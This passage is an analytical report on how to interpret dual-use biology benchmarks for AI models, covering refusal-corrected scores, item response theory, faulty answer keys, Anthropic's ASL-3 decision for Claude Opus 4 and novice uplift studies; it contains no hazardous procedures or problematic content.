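The near-equal scores also make it unlikely that SecureBio removed many questions that were unanswerable because of faulty answer keys. A score of 61% on the original test is about 196 right answers. If the revision had only removed 43 questions that no model could get right, the same 196 answers would have produced a score of 70% on VCT-v2. SecureBio may have removed many such questions while closing shortcuts lowered the model's score by about nine points, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly.

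GPT-6.2 Astra also led GPT-6 Astra by roughly three points on both versions. The two versions presumably share many questions, so the two leads are probably not independent evidence of a gain. Even if the versions shared no questions, the combined gap over 601 questions would be only 1.1 standard errors.

### Three companion tests

SecureBio has three other knowledge tests. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists them as non-public, so models are less likely to have seen the questions in training.

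The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. Both use the same all-or-nothing marking as VCT. World-Class Biology (WCB) covers specialist knowledge that only a handful of people have. A grader marks its written answers against a list of points that must or must not appear.

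| Test | Questions | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 in April 2026 | Gap needed for significance, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 22% | 52.0% | 8 points |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 56.2% | 10 |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 64.7% | 13 |
| WCB | 96 | 14% | 53.2% | 14 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than earlier models on VCT and modestly higher on HPCT, but lower on MBCT and WCB. Two models of equal ability would often produce the same pattern, though the newer model may have gained in virology and lost ground in other fields. On tests this small, total scores can confirm only very large changes. WCB is less precise than a test of 96 independent questions would be, because its 96 questions share only 46 scenarios.

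GPT-5.5's results on WCB show how much a score can change without a new generation of model. SecureBio scored it at 53.2% before release. Two months later, SecureBio reported 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and said this was about nine points better than GPT-5.5, which implies a score near 59% for the older model. The released version may have differed from the one SecureBio tested in April, or the grading or handling of refusals may have changed. The difference of about six points is twice the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on VCT.

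The open models also score close together on these tests. In the comparison by Beam's developers, the five best models on HPCT scored between 60% and 61%, a difference of at most one question out of 100. Beam came first on HPCT, third on VCT-v2 and eighth on MBCT and WCB. Beam could be better with pathogens than with routine methods, but when scores are this close, a few questions can also move a model several places.

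SecureBio collects its results on a public dashboard and combines them into a single index. It runs every model under the same conditions and expects the dashboard to show when a test has saturated. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Bryce Cai says many biology tests already have. He thinks measuring ability beyond the expert level will require new tools.

### When models refuse to answer

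Refusals make scores on these tests even harder to compare. SecureBio usually reports refusal-corrected scores, which is sensible for measuring what a model can do, since a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. But two models' corrected scores may be based on very different questions.

In its April 2026 assessment, SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 had higher corrected scores than GPT-5.5 on HPCT. However, GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the test, and Opus 4 had refused more than 90%. On a 100-question test, that means Opus 4 answered fewer than ten questions, so each answer counts for more than ten percentage points of its corrected score.

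A corrected score does set limits on what a model would have scored if it had answered everything. If r is the share of questions refused and c is the corrected score, the full score must lie between

c(1 − r), if every refused answer would have been wrong, and

c(1 − r) + r, if every one would have been right.

Suppose GPT-5.4's corrected score was 66%. With 35% of questions refused, its score on the full test could be anywhere between 43% and 78%. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% while refusing almost nothing, so it might be much better or much worse than GPT-5.4. The corrected score would overstate GPT-5.4's ability if the questions it refused were the harder ones.

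When scores are close together, even a low refusal rate can change the ranking. On WCB, 4.9% of Beam's responses were refusals. Excluding them raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and moved it from eighth place to sixth.

Evaluators can reduce the effect of refusals by comparing two models only on questions that both answered, although this may exclude the questions that matter most for safety. Developers can also give evaluators a version of the model that refuses less often. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, and the model refused none of the VCT questions, so its score of 52.0% covers the whole test. Scores obtained this way measure what the model knows, but an ordinary user with the safeguards in place may get much less help.

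## RAND's question-by-question comparison of model generations

A benchmark total gives every item the same weight, including items that every leading model answers correctly. In August 2026, the research institute RAND looked beyond overall scores in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which examines what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. Dual-use biology is biological knowledge that can be used for medicine or misused to cause harm.

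Ellison and colleagues combined item response theory with a taxonomy that helped them interpret the tasks. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. They call the tasks that still separate the models a "discriminating frontier". Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

If the RAND researchers are right, a total score that barely changes can hide progress in the skills that safety evaluators care about most. How strongly the finding supports that conclusion depends on what item response theory can show about a difficult task.

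### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory comes from educational testing. The GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools, relies on it, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Researchers proposed it for AI more than a decade ago. *AI Evaluation* (2014) suggests choosing each test item to suit the system, and giving harder items to a system that has passed the easy ones.

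The theory places test-takers and items on the same scale. In an example from *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), a system of ability 4 has an even chance of solving an item of difficulty 4. The most common version of the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance of a right answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. With a near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well on the item, and with a large a, a small increase in ability takes a model from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The quantity a(θ − b) is the log-odds of a right answer.

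Evaluators can't observe abilities, difficulties and discriminations directly, so they estimate them from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. A program searches for the values that make this table most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so researchers usually set the average ability to 0. They also usually set the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 3 means three standard deviations above the average model in the table.

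The amount an item contributes to measuring a model's ability is its information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information is highest when the model has an even chance, and it falls towards zero when success or failure is nearly certain. Adding it up over all the items gives the standard error of the ability estimate:

SE(θ) = 1 / √(sum of I)

For example, suppose a new generation raises ability from 3 to 4. An easy item has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has 3.5, and both have a discrimination of 1.5.

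| | Easy item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer at ability 3 | 98.9% | 32% |
| Chance of a right answer at ability 4 | 99.8% | 68% |
| Rise | 0.9 points | 36 points |
| Information at ability 3 | 0.024 | 0.49 |
| Information at ability 4 | 0.006 | 0.49 |

The odds of a right answer rise by the same factor on both items, about 4.5, but only the hard item has room for a large rise in score. At ability 3, the hard item carries about 20 times as much information as the easy one, so five hard items measure ability about as precisely as a hundred easy ones. At ability 4, the ratio is nearly 90.

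On a test with 900 of these easy items and 100 of the hard ones, the hard items supply 69% of the information about a model of ability 3 and 91% about a model of ability 4. So the useful part of the test shrinks as models improve, even if the test doesn't change. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) derives the same result in general form and also covers the opposite case, in which an item is too hard for every model and so can't distinguish between them.

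### What the method adds to a total score

Item response theory cannot extract information that the answers do not contain. Once the program has estimated the item values, a model's estimated ability depends only on a count of its right answers weighted by each item's discrimination. Ranking models by ability therefore usually gives nearly the same order as ranking them by total score. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between the two rankings on all six safety benchmarks they studied.

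The method can still separate models whose scores look almost identical. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Part of this spread comes from the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 100%, and the highest estimates are sensitive to single answers. A model that scores 99.9% failed on one of the 1,000 prompts, and a second failure would roughly halve its odds of a safe response.

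Spagliardi and colleagues also fitted their statistical model to WMDP-Bio, using 29 AI models' answers to all 1,273 questions. Most questions separated stronger models from weaker ones only weakly, while a few did so very strongly. The relative spread in this measure was wider than on any of the other five benchmarks. They then tried an adaptive method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025). After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level.

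Just 78 adaptively chosen questions, 6% of the test, were enough to rank ten models left out of the fit in roughly the same order as the full test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, only slightly higher than the 0.86 from 78 random questions. The adaptive method saves computing time when an evaluator wants a rough ranking, but it does much less to show whether WMDP-Bio can distinguish between the few models at the top.

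(Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer on WMDP-Bio as unsafe, since it reveals hazardous knowledge. They report that no model had a safety score above 95% and infer that the benchmark is less prone to ceiling effects. But a model that answered every question would need to get fewer than 5% right to score that high, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The most knowledgeable models bunch together at the other end of this scale.)

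### Why gains fall on difficult tasks

In the worked example, a general improvement of one unit added 36 points on the hard item and less than one point on the easy item. Leading models already get nearly all the easy tasks right, so almost any improvement in them would be concentrated in difficult tasks. RAND's main finding, that gains were concentrated there, therefore does not by itself show that models have made special progress on dangerous skills.

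Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would give stronger evidence. For example, a benchmark might have 50 hard items about planning experiments and 50 equally hard ones about the history of biology, and an older model might get 32% of each set right. If a newer model gets 68% on both, it has improved generally. If it gets 80% on planning and 56% on history, the gap between those two scores is about 2.7 standard errors, and planning has probably improved more than general ability would explain.

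The distinction may not matter much for a safety decision. A model that can newly plan a difficult experiment is a concern whether it learned planning in particular or got better at everything. RAND's finding is therefore important even if the whole gain is general, because it suggests that models have improved at the tasks that matter for safety.

Ellison and colleagues make clear, though, that the link to real risk is theoretical. Also, when the difficulty estimate comes from models' answers, "difficult" means difficult for models. Every model might fail a question about a blurry photograph that a laboratory technician could answer in seconds.

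### Few models, and models that resemble one another

AI benchmarks often have far more questions than models taking them, unlike school exams, which have thousands of test-takers and perhaps fifty questions. The shortage of test-takers is most serious for the hardest questions, because only the newest models come close to solving them.

Suppose 20 models take the hard item from the example. Four have ability 3 and the other 16 have ability 0. The information formula also measures how much each model contributes to estimating the item's difficulty:

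4 × 0.490 + 16 × 0.012 = 2.15

SE of the difficulty = 1 / √2.15 = 0.68

The 95% interval for the difficulty would run from about 2.2 to 4.8, which is much wider than the one-unit step between generations. The 16 weaker models add almost no information because they were nearly certain to fail. This calculation also understates the uncertainty, since it assumes that the evaluator already knows every model's ability and the item's discrimination.

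Discrimination can be even harder to estimate. If all four strong models pass an item and all 16 weak ones fail it, an infinitely steep curve fits the data best. If the strong models have an ability of 4, this pattern would occur by chance about one time in five for an item with a moderate true discrimination of 1.5. An evaluator who looked for the most discriminating items in a large benchmark would therefore select many whose high estimates were due to chance. Researchers can prevent the worst estimates by limiting the range of values allowed in the fitting program.

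Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested methods for estimating item response models on simulated data based on six benchmarks. Across 18,000 conditions, the classical methods sometimes became unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could run, but they gave unreliable rankings and item values when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were unevenly distributed, as they are when leading models cluster near the top of a benchmark.

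Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding ten of them provides much less evidence than adding ten unrelated models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses 114 models, no two of which have patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more.

Evidence from larger groups of models is somewhat reassuring. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses an older and simpler measure of discrimination, the correlation between success on one item and the score on the rest of the test. On MMLU, one item had a correlation of 0.84, while two others were near zero or negative. With 122 models and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the estimates of difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable when the researchers left out one developer's models at a time. The estimates could still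 be unstable for the few items that only the best models can solve.

Evaluators could also learn more from each model by recording the probability it assigns to the right answer. A model that raises this probability from 10% to 40% has improved, even if it still chooses a wrong answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that combines these probabilities with right and wrong marks. Its simulations assume that both kinds of data follow the same curve, which may not be true for real models. Companies also do not always release the probabilities.

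### Wrong keys that look like hard items

If an item's answer key is wrong, strong models will keep "failing" it. Under the formula above, a strong enough model always succeeds, so the program has to rate such an item as extremely hard or as poor at discriminating between models. Some of the hard items that seem to leave room for future progress may therefore have faulty keys.

A longer version of the formula deals with this by adding a lower and an upper limit:

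P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of matching the answer key by guessing, and d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match it. For a hard question, d should be near 1 if the key is correct. If the key is wrong, d should be near 0, because better models become less likely to give the keyed answer.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applies this idea to almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. The program fits each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flags the items that the second version explains better. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, excluding items without a single right answer. A simpler check, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%, so a test-maker could find most of the errors without item response theory.

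It is less clear how well either check would work on specialist biology. Another language model judged which answer keys were wrong, and it could make the same errors as the tested models. The researchers also assumed that every key in GPQA Diamond was correct, because checking those questions takes experts. If all the leading models make the same mistake about a laboratory method, the program could flag a correct key. The procedure cannot check items that every model gets wrong, because strong and weak models do not differ on them.

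Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem for claims about the remaining hard items than for RAND's claim about recent gains. A better model should match a wrong key less often, so an item on which newer models improved probably has a correct key, unless a model has memorised the published answer. Leaked answers could also produce false gains on hard items with correct keys. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, an item's power to distinguish between models falls in proportion to its exposure, so an item with an exposure of one half loses half that power. Testing the same models on unpublished items of similar difficulty would help to show how much of a gain came from memorisation.

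### One scale for several tests

The same mathematics can put tests of different difficulty on a common scale. The evaluator treats each benchmark as a single item, with its own difficulty and discrimination, and uses a model's score in place of the probability of a correct answer. Models scored on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks.

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a harder new one, and model B took both. For simplicity, both tests have a discrimination of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

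| Model | Old test | New test | Average of available scores | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | | 75% | 1.10 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% | 2.20 |
| C | | 60% | 60% | 3.45 |

Model B's ability is the log-odds of 90%, which is 2.20. Its 30% on the new test has log-odds of −0.85, so the new test's difficulty must be 0.85 above B's ability, at about 3.04. C scored 60% on the new test, which puts its ability 0.41 above that difficulty, at about 3.45. The step from B to C is therefore slightly larger than the step from A to B, although A and C never took the same test. On the old test, C would be expected to score about 97%, only about seven points more than B.

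The plain average ranks A, the weakest model, first because A was not run on the hard test. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) examines this problem in simulations. Simple averages were badly wrong when many results were missing and the items differed in difficulty, and item response methods offered an alternative. The paper has not yet confirmed this with real data from its main field, physical AI, which includes robots.

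Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many general benchmarks, and SecureBio uses it for its Bio Capabilities Index, the aggregate score on its public dashboard. The dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies and includes over a dozen evaluation metrics. SecureBio reports that biology capabilities are still rising.

An index of this kind helps track progress after individual tests have saturated, because newer tests can take over while the scale stays the same. But the scale's accuracy depends on the models that link the old and new tests. In the example, an unlucky score for model B on the new test would shift C's position relative to both other models, so real indices need many models that have taken both tests.

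Faulty answer keys can also compress the index. If the fit sets every benchmark's ceiling at 100%, a model that scores 94% has an estimated ability 2.75 above the benchmark's difficulty. If errors in the key lower the effective ceiling to 95%, that score is close to the maximum, and the correct figure is about 4.5. Including harder benchmarks in the fit would correct some of this error.

### When one ability is not enough

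A single scale also rests on the assumption that models improve at everything together. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores rose on VCT but fell on SecureBio's molecular biology and specialist knowledge tests. Even if those changes were real, a single index would average them and might show almost no change. Mueller and Donoughe describe SecureBio's private tests as covering distinct slices of capability, so the separate scores are worth looking at as well.

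Multidimensional item response theory gives each model more than one ability. With two, the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − k)))

where θ₁ might represent biological knowledge and θ₂ general reasoning, a₁ and a₂ are the item's weights on each, and k sets how hard the item is overall. A question about the name of a cell structure would have a large a₁ and a small a₂. If a model's knowledge falls by one unit and its reasoning rises by one, its chance on an item with equal weights stays the same, but its answers to knowledge items and reasoning items change in opposite directions.

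The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a model of this type, called BenchMIRT, to examine safety benchmarks. WMDP scores were more strongly associated with general reasoning than with safety. The association was negative because the scoring there, too, rewarded a model for refusing or failing to provide dangerous knowledge. The result covers all of WMDP, including chemistry and cybersecurity, but it suggests that some of the rise in biology scores may come from better reasoning rather than more biological knowledge.

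Results on individual items can reveal separate abilities even when total scores move together. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds, for example, a correlation of 0.50 between models' scores on a refusal test and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Separate abilities explained the models' answers to individual items better than that correlation would suggest, but someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that the two tests measured much the same thing.

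Adding dimensions requires more data, which makes the shortage of models a bigger problem. Each item now needs two weights, and the evaluator has to decide what the abilities represent. A program can find two groups of items on which models behave differently, but a biologist has to judge whether one of them measures practical laboratory skill.

### The case for publishing item-level results

All these checks, and a paired comparison of the two Grok models on WMDP-Bio, require the result on every question. SpaceXAI must have marked each answer right or wrong to calculate the totals, so publishing those marks should take very little effort.

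Recreating the data costs outsiders much more. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository for evaluation results, says the expense of collecting item-level data is often a bottleneck for this research. Its GPQA Diamond data cover 198 items and 69 models, or 13,662 answers. An agentic test with long tasks would be far more expensive per answer. *Enough is enough* points out that writing new items is also expensive, particularly in biology. Item-level results could help test-makers spend that money on questions at the difficulty levels where they lack information.

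Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold detailed results and test questions. Ho and Berg found many companies' biological evaluations opaque and suggest that companies may want to avoid spreading hazardous information, though they doubt this is the whole explanation. Detailed results could show a malicious user which model is best at a particular dangerous task. Published questions could also end up in the training data of later models.

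Most of this analysis can be done without seeing the questions, however. A developer could number the questions in random order, use the same numbers for every model, and publish only each model's score on each question. Outsiders could then run paired comparisons, estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, and flag answers in the key that may be wrong for the test's owner to check. The published scores would reveal little about dangerous biology and would not include any questions or answers that a model could memorise.

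Question-by-question scores alone would not be enough to check RAND's claim about risk, because someone has to read a task to judge whether it resembles a step in real misuse. For private tests, a few independent specialists could read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish a broad category for each, such as recall, troubleshooting or experimental planning. Other researchers could then use the categories and scores to test whether newer models had improved more on risk-relevant tasks than on equally difficult tasks of other kinds.

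## Claude Opus 4: a safety decision made when tests could no longer rule danger out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its test results were no longer low enough to rule out that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company had not concluded that the model could do this, but under its own rules, being unable to rule it out was enough to justify the safeguards.

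### What Anthropic's rules required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs at each of several AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It needs ASL-4 safeguards if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme for such weapons.

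*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires the higher level when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. Anthropic made that determination for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not make it for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 while the question was still open.

Under ASL-3, separate programs called classifiers monitor users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. More than 100 security controls make it harder to steal the model. The classifiers use some extra computing power and occasionally block a legitimate question. Anthropic said it might relax the ASL-3 measures if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

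### Results from the biology tests

In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it is above one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve measuring uplift in people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. The table lists the main ones for ASL-3.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
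|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the risk out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The expert average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level or better on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
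| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Test of DNA suppliers' safety checks | Complete success in at least one of ten cases | No complete success |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and another group used both the internet and Opus 4 without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, giving the control group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

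The ratio of 2.53 is below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but the groups were too small to show that the true ratio is also below it. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 points for each group. If that margin is the standard deviation among nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. Anthropic also judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the risk.

Ho and Berg point out that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25%, would be 125%. If scores are capped at 100%, the highest possible ratio is 4, and no model could reach this threshold for significant added risk. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot check whether scores are capped.

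Opus 4 fell short of the LAB-Bench threshold only because it was well below human level at interpreting figures. It reached human level on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning. A later model could cross the threshold just by getting better at interpreting figures, which would be weak evidence of greater danger.

The long virology tasks were the most worrying of the automated tests. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one and between the two lines on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model covered by the same system card, at ASL-2. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long tasks and had a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial.

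Anthropic was much more confident in ruling out ASL-4 than ASL-3. Opus 4 fell below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks, and an outside expert found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 at helping specialists with new threats.

### Why a low score tells an evaluator more than a high one

Ho and Berg consider a low benchmark score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score ambiguous because benchmarks leave out many real-world complications. Even a realistic-looking item may not match a real obstacle. For example, a person with bad intentions would not need to find the planted error in a ProtocolQA item, because the correct protocol is already public.

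The asymmetry follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a model is dangerous after it passes a test:

P(dangerous | pass) = p·h / ( p·h + (1 − p)·f )

Here p is the probability of danger before the test, h is the chance that a dangerous model passes, and f is the chance that a harmless one does. The numbers below are invented, with p set at 10%.

| | Useful test | Test that nearly every model passes |
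|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass (h) | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless models that pass (f) | 60% | 95% |
| Probability of danger after a fail | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 15% | 10.4% |

Failing the useful test cuts the estimated probability that a model is dangerous to a seventh, while passing raises it by only half. Almost every new model passes the other test, so a pass there barely changes the estimate, though a fail would still be informative.

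Whether to add safeguards also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as adding them to a harmless one. Adding them is then better whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. If the model failed the useful test, the probability would fall below that level. With a test that every model passes, the probability stays near 10%, so the evaluator should add the safeguards even though the test has provided almost no evidence of danger.

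Ho and Berg reach a similar conclusion. They don't think the existing evaluations are strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they consider Anthropic's decision largely justified because the risk is plausible and the tests could not rule it out.

### Thresholds and rankings need different information

A test can be good for ranking models but useless for applying a threshold, or the reverse. An evaluator can rank two models only if their scores differ by more than the noise. Applying a threshold requires knowing only which side of it a model is on, but the evaluator also needs some reason to believe that risk begins near that threshold.

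Anthropic's models scored too similarly on the 33 weapons knowledge questions to be ranked. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than experts on 17, and two older models did so on 18. But Opus 4's score of 52% has a standard error of about 9 points, which puts it roughly three and a half standard errors below the threshold of 27 questions. Opus 4 was therefore fairly clearly below the threshold even on this small test, though Anthropic warns that the human grading was unreliable.

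In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model must select every correct statement about a troublesome experiment. Anthropic called the test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8% and faulty questions were unlikely to account for the rest. They are right that the test still had plenty of room for comparing models, but it could no longer rule out danger because models already scored above its 22.1% threshold. Anthropic seems to have meant "saturated" in the sense that the test could no longer rule out danger, because it also uses the word in the system card for a programming test that was "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation".

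Sonnet 3.7 had passed the virology threshold without needing ASL-3, so Anthropic evidently didn't regard a pass as enough evidence of danger. Raising the threshold to a level that new models might fail, such as 40%, would have helped only if there were a reason to think that risk begins there. An expert average is a convenient reference point, but it has no known connection to what an amateur could do.

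Once every new model passes the same threshold, the result also no longer provides warning of further gains in capability. OpenAI's best score on the virology test has risen from about 44% to 61% since o3, but every model along the way would pass a threshold of 22.1%. A pass-or-fail result would likewise miss the gains that RAND found on difficult items.

One alternative is to compare each model with its predecessor, as Anthropic did using SecureBio's "creative biology" questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 45% (±8 points) and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41% (±10 points). Anthropic took the similar scores as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. But five successive gains of four points would take a model from 41% to 61%, even if each gain were too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic acknowledges this danger, comparing it to slowly boiling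 a frog, and did not treat the result as strong evidence for ruling out ASL-4. Comparing every new model with the same reference model would avoid the problem if evaluators kept testing the reference model under the same conditions.

### From ASL-3 to two biological thresholds

ASL-3 became the normal level for Anthropic's leading models. Anthropic (2025) applied it to Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the same level. In February 2026, the company revised its policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Many of the older evaluations had saturated by then. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports that consider both its models' capabilities and the safeguards in place.

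Anthropic still uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places the model past CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's leading models are already past CB-1, so the open question for each new one is whether it has reached CB-2.

In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. As with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had a model close to a threshold and could not say clearly whether it had crossed it, this time at a higher level of ability.

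For models that are not its strongest, Anthropic relies heavily on comparison with models it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one, and the Opus 5 card finds that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. This shortcut is sensible, because a model that is no better than one already assessed should not need a completely new investigation.

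But the comparison depends on ranking the models, which saturated tests do poorly. Even on the virology test, a model that was several points better could appear no better. Any doubt about the reference model also applies to the model compared with it. If Mythos 5 is near the CB-2 threshold, showing that another model is about as capable does little to show that the other model is safely below it.

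### Novices answering biology questions

Benchmarks don't show how much a model helps a person, but researchers can study this directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices working on eight sets of in silico (computer-based) biology tasks. The novices used either several leading models or only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

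Ten people without a science background, most trained in subjects such as English, film or psychology, took the written tests. They alternated between the two conditions from task to task, so the researchers could compare each person's results in both. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer coding tasks, each in only one condition. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a virology question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

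| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

(Zhang and colleagues show the missing figure in a chart.) On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, more than five times the 5.1% scored by those without. All-or-nothing marking makes the difference look larger than it is. If every question had five independent statements, these scores would mean judging about 77% of statements correctly instead of 55%. That is still a large improvement, from little better than guessing to about the level of the experts. The novices with models scored 5.5 points higher than the experts, but they saw only 60 of the questions, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

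Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests. That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%.

Models working alone often did better than the people using them. The Hindustan Times article reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test, about twice the novices' 28%. But that comparison seems to mix two generations, because the novices used models from mid-2025 and the article appeared a year later. A fairer figure is o3's 43.8% on the full test, still well above the novices' score. The novices apparently rejected some good answers or failed to ask for them, although most tried to check what the models told them.

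The pattern had exceptions. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from the test online. On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a clear difference. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so a model had less to add.

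### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether help of this kind carries over to physical work. In their randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 models or the internet only. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the trial can exclude only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 3, so the models could have cut the odds of success to a fifth or tripled them. If the models had truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require roughly 320 people in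 each group.

Scores near zero are compressed much like scores near a ceiling. When almost everyone fails to finish, counting finishers cannot show whether one group got further than the other. Marking each step separately would give more information, as partial credit does on LifeSciBench.

### What high scores imply for risk

People who favour precaution argue that danger can grow while scores stay flat. They can point to RAND's finding that recent gains were mostly on difficult items, and to the long tasks on which Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7. Since an attack could do enormous harm and safeguards are a comparatively small burden, they would rather add them too early than wait for proof that they are needed.

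Supporters of precaution take Zhang and colleagues' results to show that people with no biology training can already reach specialist level on some written problems. They also worry about the gap between the novices and the models alone, because users could get more out of the same models with practice. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers and governments should either show that a model does not make dangerous biology easier or put much stronger safeguards in place. Supporters of precaution would add that Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate and used models that are now more than a year old.

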